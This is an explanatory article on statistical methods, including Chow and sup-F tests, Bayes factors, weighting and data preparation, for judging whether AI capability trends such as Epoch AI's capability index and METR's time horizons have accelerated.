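# Statistical tests for detecting structural breaks in AI capability trends

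## What it means for a trend in AI capability to break

A structural break is a lasting change in the level or slope of a trend, starting at a particular date. Economists developed the standard tests for structural breaks on data such as national output and inflation. Analysts now apply the same idea to measures of AI capability, because several of them rose along a fairly straight line for some years and then appeared to steepen. The measurements scatter widely, and scatter alone can make a straight line look bent, so a test for a break helps judge whether the bend is more than scatter.

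Forecasters want to know whether a trend has broken because their dates depend on the pace of progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved its forecasts of AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to 2027, mainly because the evaluation organisation METR had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past. The question also matters to companies. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes how Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling of the pace as a threshold.

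### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Researchers usually measure a model with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks scored from 0 to 100%. A single benchmark measures long-run progress poorly because weak models all score near zero, strong ones all score near the top, and the useful period in between may last only months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows trends in AI, therefore combines many benchmarks (41, according to its *Overview*) into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

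An S-shaped curve, the sigmoid, links the index to the scores. In the formula that Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives, a model *m* with capability *C* should get this score on a benchmark *b* with difficulty *D*:

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)}}$$

When capability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. The expected score rises with capability, and the benchmark's slope, α, sets how quickly it changes around that midpoint. Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, a model with an ECI of 140 should score 25% and a model with an ECI of 150 should score 72%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08, the same two models should score 39% and 59%. The same ten-point difference in capability produces an expected gap of 47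 percentage points on ARC-AGI but only 20 on WeirdML, which is a good reason not to look for breaks in raw benchmark scores.

A computer fits all the capabilities and difficulties at once. It can do so because many models have taken several benchmarks, and a model with scores on an easy test and a hard one ties both tests to a common scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, included no release dates or computing power in the fit, yet its capability estimates still rose roughly in a straight line over time. This is useful for anyone testing for breaks, since the straightness comes from the data and not from the method. However, the method assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, which Ho and colleagues concede is not literally true. Some Claude models, for instance, do better on a coding benchmark than the fit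 predicts and worse on a benchmark that includes images.

The ECI's units are arbitrary: Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model relative to those two. A score of 155 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other scores. Epoch AI intends a ten-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, and treats a steeper slope as faster progress.

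### The time horizon

METR measures capability in a more familiar unit, human working time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model is expected to complete half the time. GPT-5's horizon is around 2 hours and 17 minutes. This figure describes how hard the tasks are, not how long GPT-5 works on them. AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

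Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, ranging from one-second choices to projects of around 30 hours, and timed skilled people on most of them. They then ran AI models on the same tasks and fitted a curve for each model that predicts its chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. A model's time horizon is the human time at which its curve crosses 50%. Between 2019 and early 2025, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

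Whether a trend has broken depends on what steady progress would look like. If a quantity doubles at regular intervals, its logarithm rises in a straight line. Horizons of 15, 30, 60 and 120 minutes, for example, are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale because each is double the last, even though the gaps between them grow from 15 minutes to 60. Analysts therefore test the logarithm. The slope then measures doublings per year, and a change in slope means a change in the doubling time. Someone who tested the plain minutes against a straight line could find a "break" in a perfectly steady exponential.

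With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. These are slopes of about 1.9, 2.8 and 4.1 doublings per year. The later the starting date, the faster the estimated trend. A break would produce this pattern, but a trend that accelerated smoothly would too, and a few measurements near the end that were high by chance might also produce it.

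The two series overlap a good deal. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores accounted for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, and when Epoch AI launched the ECI, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Finding a break in both series is informative, but less so than two independent confirmations would be, because the series include many of the same models.

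### Level shifts, one-off jumps and slope changes

Suppose an index rises by 1.5 points a quarter, or 6 points a year. After the third quarter something changes. The table shows what could happen next.

| Case | Index at the start and after each quarter | Gain in each quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Steady trend | 130, 131.5, 133, 134.5, 136, 137.5, 139 | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 |
| Level shift (one-off jump) | 130, 131.5, 133, 134.5, 141, 142.5, 144 | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 6.5, 1.5, 1.5 |
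| Slope change | 130, 131.5, 133, 134.5, 138, 141.5, 145 | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 |
| Both | 130, 131.5, 133, 134.5, 143, 146.5, 150 | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 8.5, 3.5, 3.5 |

In a level shift, the line moves up or down and then continues at its old slope. An upward level shift is also called a one-off jump, and in this example it adds five extra points to the index once. In a slope change, the line has no step but rises faster or slower from some date on. At the end of the table, the index is at 144 after the jump and 145 after the slope change. A year later it would be at 150 and 159 respectively, and that wider gap is most of what matters to a forecaster.

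Real data can contain both a jump and a change in slope. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, best described by a one-off jump together with a trend two to three times as fast. The change came with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier on the ECI rises by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models, the rates used in the table. Because the two groups' release dates overlap, these rates are not a clean before-and-after estimate for the frontier as a whole.

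The right-hand column of the table shows a fact that makes testing simpler. Write *y* for the index in quarter *t*, *b* for the old slope, and *d* for the slope added after the break date τ:

$$y_t = a + b\,t + d\,\max(0,\,t-\tau)$$

Subtracting each quarter's value from the next gives the quarterly gain, which is *b* before the break and *b + d* after it. A change of slope in the index is therefore a change in the average gain, from 1.5 to 3.5 in the example. A break in which the average of a series moves from one value to another is called a mean shift, so a method that detects mean shifts can detect changes of slope when applied to the gains.

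According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

A one-off jump, by contrast, breaks the level of the index but leaves the underlying growth rate unchanged. It appears in the quarterly gains as a single outlier of 6.5, with gains of 1.5 on either side. With little data, a jump is easy to confuse with a slope change, because the three gains after the change average 3.2 for the jump and 3.5 for the slope change. Progress also may not change on a particular date. Epoch AI notes that real accelerations may be more gradual than a single breakpoint implies.

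### Noise and residuals

Unlike the numbers in the table, real measurements contain noise, which is variation unrelated to the trend, such as luck in a particular run or a set of tasks that happens to suit one model. For example, Claude Fable 5 became the top model on the ECI in June 2026 with a score of 162.5, against 161.7 for GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for the two run from about 159 to 166 and from 159 to 165. At 14 points a year, each interval spans more than five months of progress, which is much larger than the 0.8-point gap between the models.

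Time horizon estimates are even noisier for the most capable models, because METR has few tasks that those models fail. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, cites METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. That interval spans almost four doublings, or about two years of progress at the old seven-month pace. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration of those months might be real or might be a statistical artifact. METR now warns that its current tasks cannot give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

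An analyst can observe the residual, which is the gap between a measured value and the fitted line, but not the noise itself, because the true trend is unknown. If the line predicts 158 for some date and the model scores 160, the residual is 2. When the line is correct, the measured values scatter above and below it with little pattern. If the analyst fits one straight line to a series that has steepened, the points at both ends tend to lie above the line and those near the bend below it. This pattern is easier to see when the noise is small.

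### What a p-value means

A classical test starts from the null hypothesis that nothing changed, which here means the data follow a single steady trend plus noise. The analyst picks a measure of how broken the data look, then calculates the p-value, which is how often a steady trend would look at least that broken by chance. If 30 out of 1,000 simulated steady trends, with the same noise and the same number of points, look at least as broken as the real series, the p-value is 0.03.

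Analysts often report a break when the p-value falls below 0.05, a threshold at which 5% of steady trends will be wrongly reported as broken. A test can also miss a real break. The probability that it detects one is called its power, which rises with the size of the break and the number of measurements and falls with the noise. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, the fourth of its measures, but warned that the test had limited power because there was only about a year of data from before the reasoning models. When power is low, a high p-value is only weak evidence that the trend was steady.

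A p-value is calculated on the assumption that there was no break, so a p-value of 0.03 does not mean there is a 3% chance that there was no break. If 100 of 1,000 series contain a break, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 50% power will, on average, correctly detect 50 breaks and produce 45 false alarms among the 900 series without one. Nearly half of the 95 results with p-values below 0.05 would therefore be wrong.

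### From prior to posterior

To get the probability of a break, one needs to know how common breaks were to begin with. This is the prior, the probability of a break before looking at the data. In the example it is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The Bayes factor then measures how strongly the data favour one hypothesis: it is how many times more probable they are if there was a break than if there was none. An alarm occurs in 50% of broken series and 5% of steady ones, so its Bayes factor is 10. Multiplying gives the odds after seeing the data:

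$$\text{posterior odds}=\text{prior odds}\times\text{Bayes factor}=\frac{1}{9}\times 10=\frac{10}{9}$$

Odds of 10 to 9 are a posterior probability of about 53%, which matches the 50 correct reports among 95. With the same evidence, someone who began at even odds would end at 10 to 1, or about 91%. In practice, an analyst computes the Bayes factor from the whole series, not just from whether there was an alarm. This requires a further assumption about how large a break one would have expected, because the probability of the data "if there was a break" depends on that size.

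Epoch AI uses this kind of reasoning to compute the ECI. It starts from wide, flat priors for each model's capability, updates them on the benchmark scores, and publishes the posterior mean with a 90% interval.

Analysts can test whether progress has sped up in two ways. One is the sup-F test, the classical method for a break at an unknown date. The analyst tries every plausible date, keeps the one where a break improves the fit most, and calculates a p-value, which is the probability of seeing an improvement at least that large if the trend were steady. A Bayesian analyst instead calculates the posterior probability that the mean growth rate has changed, which depends on the prior. The two analysts can both be right about the same series even if the first gets a p-value of 0.04 and the second, who considered a break unlikely before seeing the data, now puts its probability at about 50%.

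## Turning model scores into a series that can be tested

Both methods start from a list of dates and values, which an analyst has to build from the scores of a hundred or more models. Several choices in building the list can create or hide a bend in the trend.

### Which models to include

Most analysts test the frontier series, which contains only the models that beat every earlier model. For its April 2026 study of acceleration, Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways to see whether the conclusions depended on this choice.

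| Preparation | What goes into the series |
|---|---|
| Frontier series | Each model that scored strictly higher than all earlier ones |
| Named releases | The main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants |
| Daily maximum | The best score available on each day, carried forward until the next record |
| Daily interpolation | One value per day on a straight line from each record to the next |

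Epoch AI's table of ECI scores, which covers models up to December 2025, shows how much the four can differ. GPT-5 set a record of 150.0 on 7 August 2025, GPT-5 Pro raised it to 150.3 on 7 October, and Gemini 3 Pro raised it to 154.0 on 18 November. These are the only new entries in the frontier series for those months. An analyst using named releases would also keep GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which all scored below the record at the time. For 28 October, halfway between the last two records, the daily maximum is 150.3 and the interpolated value is 152.2. Nobody could have calculated the interpolated value on that day, because it depends on a model that Google released three weeks later. Interpolation is therefore fine for studying the past but not for monitoring.

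The frontier series is biased towards lucky scores, since a model is more likely to set a record if noise raises its score. Suppose several companies release models with a true capability of 150, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of three such models will score 151.7 on average, and the best of ten will score 153.1. So the record tends to rise as companies release more models, even if true capability stays the same. Named releases mostly avoid this problem because a flagship stays in the series however it scores, though someone has to judge which models are flagships.

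When a record is carried forward day by day, the daily values share its measurement error. Between 7 August and 11 December 2025, the daily maximum has 127 values, but they come from three measurements. If Gemini 3 Pro's score is two points too high, so is every daily value until the next record. A standard formula that treats the days as independent would make the average look about six and a half times as precise as it is (the square root of 127/3). Epoch AI allowed for this when it checked how stable its results were, dropping single releases from the release-based series but whole blocks of 10% of the data from the daily ones.

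The daily maximum can also make a faster release schedule look like faster progress. GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, but after Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed 17 times and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. If true progress is a steady 6 points a year and every new model lands exactly on the trend, then with one release a year the carried-forward record is on average six months out of date, or 3 points too low. With a release every two months, it is on average one month out of date, or half a point too low. Moving from the first schedule to the second would therefore add 2.5 points to the daily maximum's rise with no change in true progress. Interpolation removes this effect. Epoch AI's main conclusions held under all four preparations, so the release schedule alone probably does not explain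 the acceleration it found.

### Which scale to use

A trend that is straight on one scale may bend on another. Suppose successive models, released at equal intervals, score 5%, 12%, 27% and 50% on a benchmark. The gains grow from 7 to 15 to 23 percentage points, which looks like acceleration. But the logit, which is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, rises by about 1 each time, from −2.9 to −2.0 to −1.0 to 0. If the logit kept rising at this rate, the next scores would be 73%, 88% and 95%, and anyone testing the raw percentages would find a slowdown.

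Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by a constant, does not affect a test for breaks, because a straight line stays straight. The result is therefore the same whether the analyst measures time horizons in natural logarithms, as Epoch AI does, or in doublings, and it does not depend on the decision to put GPT-5 at 150. Only a change that stretches some parts of the scale more than others can create or remove a break.

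The ECI's scale depends on its link function, the S-shaped curve that relates capability to benchmark score. Under that curve, going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark takes the same gain in capability as going from 73% to 88%. Ho and colleagues also tried a clipped straight line, on which the score rises in proportion to capability until it reaches 100%. With that line, the first gain is about one and a half times the second. The two versions explained 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation in benchmark scores, so the fit gives little reason to prefer one. The choice should mostly affect the gaps between neighbouring models, because many overlapping benchmarks determine each long stretch of the index.

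A score of exactly 100% would imply infinite capability under the S-shaped curve, so Epoch AI replaces it with 99.9%. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, a score of 99.9% would by itself put a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% would put it 22 points above. The model's other scores pull the estimate back, but *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) reports that the choice of replacement value still affects the results. This is a problem for a break test because the newest models are the most likely to have perfect scores.

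### Whether the benchmarks could have produced the bend

A deeper objection is that the ECI assumes a curve of the same shape for every benchmark, apart from where it sits and how steep it is. If each benchmark could have its own shape, the scores would tell us the order of the models but not the distances between them. Write the expected score on benchmark *b* as a function *f* of capability *C*, and let *g* be any function that preserves order. Then

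$$f_b(C)=\left(f_b\circ g^{-1}\right)\big(g(C)\big)$$

The right-hand side uses a new set of curves and a new capability scale but predicts exactly the same scores. An analyst could therefore choose *g* to straighten a bent trend. A slope change depends on distances along the capability scale, so finding one rests partly on the assumption that the curves share a common shape.

If an index's frontier rises 6 points a year until it reaches 130 and 14 points a year afterwards, shrinking every distance above 130 by a factor of 2.3 makes the trend straight. But every benchmark's curve then has to be 2.3 times as steep above 130 as the common shape would allow. On a benchmark with a difficulty near 130, that would be a visible kink in the middle of the curve. Anyone can look for such kinks in benchmarks that both older and newer models took. Smaller distortions would be harder to see, so this objection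 is much stronger against a break of 20% than against one of 130%.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the index. Benchmark writers aim for tests that are hard but not impossible for current models, and around 2024 they produced many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Companies released the first reasoning models at about the same time. If the mix of tests shifted towards what these models did best, the index could have started rising faster while other abilities improved at their old pace. The benchmarks' weights are also somewhat arbitrary. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence.

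Time horizons might have the same weakness, because METR's original task set combined very short software tasks with much longer ones. A long task resembles a chain of short steps that must all succeed. If a model's reliability per step rises from 98% to 99%, its success on a one-step task barely changes, but its success on a 50-step task rises from 36% to 61%. The same improvement may therefore affect the two sets of tasks differently, and the fitted trend could bend where one set gives way to the other. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in the ECI to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in time horizons to October 2024. Both could reflect one real event, or both could be artefacts of giving multi-step tests to models trained for multi-step reasoning.

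The evidence so far does not settle this. When Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random 100 times, the frontier's median slope was 0.54 units a year on their original scale, against 0.55 with all the data, and 95% of the slopes fell between 0.43 and 0.64. This suggests the average rate is robust, but it is weaker evidence about the bend, because a random subset keeps roughly the same mix of old and new tests. They also compared benchmarks that companies report in their publicity with those they leave out. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, equivalent to less than three months of progress, and the average p-value was 0.22. This is evidence against heavy gaming of benchmarks, which is a separate problem from a changing mix.

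Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, which is a single benchmark and so cannot be affected by changes in the mix of benchmarks. A sceptic who attributes the acceleration in other measures to such changes would expect this result. Epoch AI's alternative explanation is that WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that companies have not focused on in recent training. The three measures that did accelerate lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and training is easier. If this explanation is right, the speed-up is real but narrower than the word "capabilities" implies.

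If the most valuable work requires long chains of reasoning, an index that shifts towards reasoning is tracking what people care about, and its mix should change as models improve. But the single number then measures different things at different dates. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) replaces it with four numbers, for fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. A break could appear on one axis and not on the others. The extra axes introduce instability, however. Four of the ten runs settled on a different solution, which moved the projected dates for passing human experts by anything from a few months to years.

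Several checks would test the objection more directly. An analyst could refit the index with other link functions, score each model using only benchmarks that existed before its release, or let a benchmark's slope depend on whether it came out before or after the model. The analyst could also keep only benchmarks of similar steepness that cover the range on both sides of the 2024 bend, though this would reduce the test's power. If the break disappeared under a reasonable change of link function, that would be strong evidence against it. If it survived these checks, that would be weaker evidence in its favor, because they all still use benchmarks that people designed with current models in mind.

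### What to put on the horizontal axis

Forecasters usually prefer to plot scores against release dates because they want to know when something will happen. But a release date only roughly indicates when a company achieved a capability. If companies begin releasing models sooner after training, the public trend will speed up for a while with no change in the underlying research.

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, answers a different question. Ho and colleagues describe capability as a straight line in the logarithm of compute *F*:

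$$C=k\ln F+b$$

Here *k* is the return to more compute, and *b* rises as algorithms improve. They estimated *k* at 0.168 from three families of Llama models, and found that *b* rose by about 0.297 a year among frontier models. If training compute grows fourfold a year, capability should rise by 0.168 × ln 4 + 0.297, or 0.53 units a year. If compute starts growing tenfold a year, capability should rise by 0.68 units a year. A test of capability against date could then find a 29% acceleration even though the relationship between capability and compute has not changed.

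A break in a scaling curve thus suggests a change in methods, whereas a break in the trend over time may come from a change in spending alone. But *k* is uncertain, with estimates from 0.12 to 0.20 across the three families, and companies often disclose too little for anyone to calculate their training compute. Training compute also excludes the compute a reasoning model uses while answering, which grew just as the trend appeared to bend.

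Some analysts plot one capability score against another, as Ho and colleagues did with the time horizon and their own index. This plot can show that the relationship between the two measures has changed, so it is useful for checking the measures themselves. It cannot reveal a general acceleration, because if progress doubles in speed on both measures at once, the points move along the same line faster. Noise in the score on the horizontal axis also flattens the fitted line. If the early scores are noisier than the late ones, that difference alone can make the slope appear to change.

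### Scores with unequal errors

A series usually mixes precise scores with very uncertain ones. The ECI rows below come from Epoch AI's table of scores up to December 2025, and the time horizon comes from METR.

| Model and measure | Estimate | Published interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023), ECI | 125.8 | 114.6 to 132.7 | 18.1 points |
| o1, ECI | 142.3 | 139.9 to 143.8 | 3.9 points |
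| Claude Opus 4.5, ECI | 149.9 | 146.6 to 152.6 | 6.0 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro, ECI | 154.0 | 151.5 to 158.4 | 6.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5, time horizon | 289 minutes | 109 to 1,225 minutes | 3.5 doublings |

METR calculates its intervals by resampling the tasks many times and estimating the horizon again each time. Past intervals usually extended about a factor of two in each direction, or two doublings in total. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is wider and lopsided even on a logarithmic scale, extending 1.4 doublings below the estimate and 2.1 above it.

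In these data, the ECI is least certain at the start of its series, while the time horizon is least certain at the end. An estimate of acceleration compares the slope before a break with the slope after it, so in each series one of the two slopes is estimated from poor measurements.

Ordinary least squares, the usual way to fit a line, minimizes the sum of the squared residuals and weights every point equally. Epoch AI fitted its curves this way. Weighted least squares gives more weight to more precise points, typically in proportion to one over the square of the error. GPT-4 would then get about a seventh of the weight of Gemini 3 Pro. On the time horizon, Claude Opus 4.5 would get about a third of the weight of a model whose interval spans the usual two doublings.

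Applied naively to the ECI, this rule breaks down. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no intervals, because they are the two fixed points of the scale. Their weights would be infinite, and the line would have to pass through both. The remedy is to recognise that even a perfectly measured model can sit above or below the trend. If *s* is the standard error of a model's score and *v* is the typical scatter of true capability around the trend, a better weight is

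$$w=\frac{1}{s^2+v^2}$$

With a scatter of 3 points, models with standard errors of 5, 2 and 0 get weights of 1/34, 1/13 and 1/9. The best-measured model counts 3.8 times as much as the worst, whereas without the scatter term its weight would be infinite. Weighting time horizons makes a recent break harder to detect, because the newest models count for less, but it also makes a false alarm from one model that scored high by chance less likely.

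Weighting does not correct errors that many models share. METR notes that its errors are correlated between models, so comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise than their separate intervals suggest. Averaging the human times differently would raise the averages by about 25%, but if the rise were even across tasks, it would shift the whole logarithmic series up without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length is more serious because it can change the slope. Most of METR's longer tasks have estimated human times rather than measured ones. If those estimates were double the true times and the times for short tasks were right, the series would show a spurious doubling for the latest models. METR acknowledges that such an error could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

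### Scores that change after publication

Old ECI scores can change, much as governments revise old figures for national output. Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together, so a new result on one benchmark can shift the scores of models that nobody has retested. New benchmarks are especially likely to cause this. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, since few models do well on them at first, and later results can correct that.

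Two sets of scores from late 2025 show how much the measured gain between two models can differ. Ho and colleagues used an earlier scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. If that scale is converted so that these models score 130 and 150, Claude 2 scores 120.2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 139.8. In Epoch AI's table, Claude 2 scores 119.2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 141.6. The gain between them is 15% larger in the second set, though neither model changed. This difference is small compared with a doubling of the pace, but it could easily change the result of a borderline test.

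A revision can also change which models belong to the frontier series. In the table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is left out of the series because Gemini 1.5 Pro had scored 132.3 a month earlier, with an interval from 125.2 to 134.0. A modest downward revision to Gemini 1.5 Pro's score would add Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the series, right where Epoch AI found the bend.

The method for calculating an index sometimes changes, and splicing scores from different versions can create a jump at the splice. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presented a new version of the index with better-justified uncertainty and direct comparisons between models. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Before comparing that score with an older one, an analyst should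 check that both come from the same fit.

The Bayesian version produces many plausible sets of scores for all the models at once, so an analyst can run the break test on each set. If the break appears in nearly all of them, errors in the scores probably did not create it.

### What to decide before looking at the data

Four preparations, three scales and two weighting schemes make 24 possible tests. If the tests were independent and nothing had changed, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 71%. They overlap heavily, so the true figure is lower, but it is still well above 5%. An analyst should therefore write down these choices first:

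- the rule for including models, with one value per release unless the test allows for repeated values
- the scale, and the reason why steady progress should be straight on it
- the horizontal axis, and whether the question is about time, compute or agreement between measures
- the weights, including the allowance for scatter around the trend
- the version of the index, with a saved copy and the date of download
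- the one analysis that will count as the main result, and the alternatives to report whether or not they agree with it

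## Running a sup-F test

A trend with a break has more parameters than a steady trend, so it always fits the data at least as well. The sup-F test helps the analyst judge whether the improvement is larger than chance would explain. Econometricians developed the test in stages, starting with the easiest case, in which the analyst already knows when any break would have occurred.

### A break at a known date

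Suppose a capability index gained these numbers of points in twelve successive quarters:

1, 3, 2, 4, 1, 2, 3, 0, 4, 3, 5, 4

A steeper trend would raise the average gain, which was 2 points in the first eight quarters and 4 in the last four. We assume for now that the analyst had a reason to expect a break after quarter 8 before seeing these numbers.

Chow (1960), in *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions*, set out the test for this situation. The method was older, but according to Hansen (1992), Chow seems to have been the first to use it to check whether a relationship was stable over time.

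The analyst begins by fitting one average, 2.67, to all twelve quarters. The residual sum of squares (RSS), which is the total squared distance between the data and the fit, is 24.67. The analyst then fits separate averages before and after the break. The RSS is 12 for the first eight quarters and 2 for the last four, or 14 in total. The F-statistic compares this improvement with the noise that remains:

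$$F=\frac{(\text{RSS}_0-\text{RSS}_1)/q}{\text{RSS}_1/(n-p)}$$

RSS₀ is the RSS without a break, and RSS₁ is the RSS with one. The number of parameters that may change at the break is *q*, the number of data points is *n*, and the number of parameters in the fit with the break is *p*. In this example *q* is 1, because only the average may change, *n* is 12, and *p* is 2, because there are two averages. This gives

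$$F=\frac{(24.67-14)/1}{14/(12-2)}=\frac{10.67}{1.4}=7.6$$

If growth had been steady, F would usually be around 1 or lower, and with independent, normally distributed noise it would exceed 4.96 only 5% of the time. A value of 7.6 has a p-value of 0.02, so the analyst would report a break.

This p-value is correct only if the analyst chose the date without looking at the data. Hansen gives the example of the 1974 oil shock. Economists believe the shock slowed growth because they saw growth slow afterwards, so a Chow test at 1974 cannot confirm it. Testing for a break at the release of the first reasoning models has the same problem if the analyst picked that date because scores rose faster afterwards.

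### Searching over dates

Analysts rarely know the break date in advance. Quandt, also in 1960, proposed calculating F at every candidate date and keeping the largest value. Econometricians now call this value sup-F, from "supremum", meaning least upper bound. If the break must have at least three quarters on each side, the example has seven candidate dates.

| Last quarter before the break | Average gain before | Average gain after | RSS₁ | F |
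|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.00 | 2.89 | 22.89 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 2.75 | 24.50 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 2.20 | 3.00 | 22.80 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 2.17 | 3.17 | 21.67 | 1.4 |
| 7 | 2.29 | 3.20 | 22.23 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 14.00 | 7.6 |
| 9 | 2.22 | 4.00 | 17.56 | 4.1 |

The sup-F is 7.6, and the estimated break comes after quarter 8. But the analyst can no longer use 4.96 as the threshold, because a steady series now has seven chances to produce an F above it, which raises the false-alarm rate well above 5%.

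Quandt found in sampling experiments that the usual chi-squared distribution did not fit the statistic produced by searching for a break date, and he drew up an empirical table instead. The standard theory does not apply because it assumes that every parameter has a meaning under both hypotheses, and the break date has no meaning if the series has no break. Hansen notes that economists made little use of Quandt's test for about thirty years because nobody had worked out its theoretical distribution.

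### The limit for an unknown date

Andrews published widely used limits for the search in 1993. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, corrected them and recalculated the whole table with 100,000 simulations instead of 10,000. The original limits for breaks in eight parameters were too low, so tests meant to have a 5% false-alarm rate actually had a rate of about 8%.

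The corrected limits for a break in one parameter include these:

| Share of the series left out at each end | 10% limit | 5% limit | 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (only the midpoint remains) | 2.69 | 3.79 | 6.63 |
| 30% | 5.93 | 7.47 | 10.84 |
| 25% | 6.35 | 7.87 | 11.28 |
| 15% | 7.12 | 8.68 | 12.16 |
| 5% | 8.13 | 9.71 | 13.17 |

Leaving out candidate dates near the ends is called trimming. Three of twelve quarters is 25%, so the 5% limit for the example is 7.87, and the sup-F of 7.6 is just below it. Interpolating between the 5% and 10% limits gives a p-value of about 0.056. The evidence is the same as before, but the p-value has nearly tripled because the analyst had to search for the date.

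The 50% row allows only one possible break date, so there is no search, and the limit is close to the 3.84 of an ordinary chi-squared test. Searching over the middle half of the series raises the limit to 7.87, about double. In a long series, an F of 7.87 at a date chosen in advance would have a p-value of 0.005, a tenth of the 0.05 that an ordinary test requires.

When several parameters may change at once, the analyst has to multiply F by *q*, the number of those parameters, before comparing it with the table (Zivot, 2003, *Lectures on Structural Change*). For a line whose level and slope may both change, *q* is 2 and the 5% critical value with 15% trimming is 11.72, so F itself has to exceed 5.86.

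These limits also assume that the analyst tests a finished series once. Someone who reruns the test after every new model will get false alarms more than 5% of the time.

### How much to trim

When the split is near either end of the series, one side has very few points, so one or two unusual measurements can produce a large F. A segment with a single point fits its own average perfectly, however noisy that point is. Zivot repeats Andrews's advice to exclude the first and last 15% of the series as candidate break dates if nothing is known about when the break occurred.

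Trimming delays the detection of recent breaks. In the example, the analyst cannot test for a break until three quarters after it happened. This is a serious drawback for anyone tracking AI, since the newest change in pace usually matters most. Trimming less allows later break dates, but searching more dates raises the critical value. With 15% trimming, the critical value is 8.68, and the example's test statistic falls further short of it.

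The choice of trimming can also change the result. If the analyst had required four quarters on each side, the split after quarter 8 would still have been allowed, and the 30% row would have applied. The limit in that row is 7.47, so the same sup-F of 7.6 would have exceeded it. Because three and four quarters are both reasonable minimums, the analyst should fix the trimming in advance, along with which models and which scale to use.

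Andrews calculated the limits for long series, and twelve quarters is a short one. We can check the example without the table by reordering the gains. If growth was steady and the quarters were independent, every order of the twelve gains was equally likely. Of the 495 ways to choose which four gains come last, 17 (3.4%) would give an F of at least 7.6 for a split after quarter 8. The ordinary formula gives 2%. About 6.5% of all orderings reach 7.6 at quarter 4 or quarter 8, and including the other dates can only raise this figure.

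The p-value from shuffling is therefore at least 0.065, whether the minimum is three quarters or four. The result looked significant against the 7.47 limit partly because that limit is meant for longer series. Growth may still have doubled from 2 to 4 points a quarter, and a Bayesian could put a probability on that, but these twelve quarters do not rule out a steady trend at the 5% level.

### Data that already have a trend

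The twelve gains have no trend under the null hypothesis, so the analyst only needs to fit averages. Many analysts instead fit lines to the index itself, with the date as the explanatory variable. *Testing for Structural Change in Conditional Models* (Hansen, 1998) showed that the standard limits can be wrong in such cases, because they are derived for explanatory variables that do not trend or change their behaviour during the sample.

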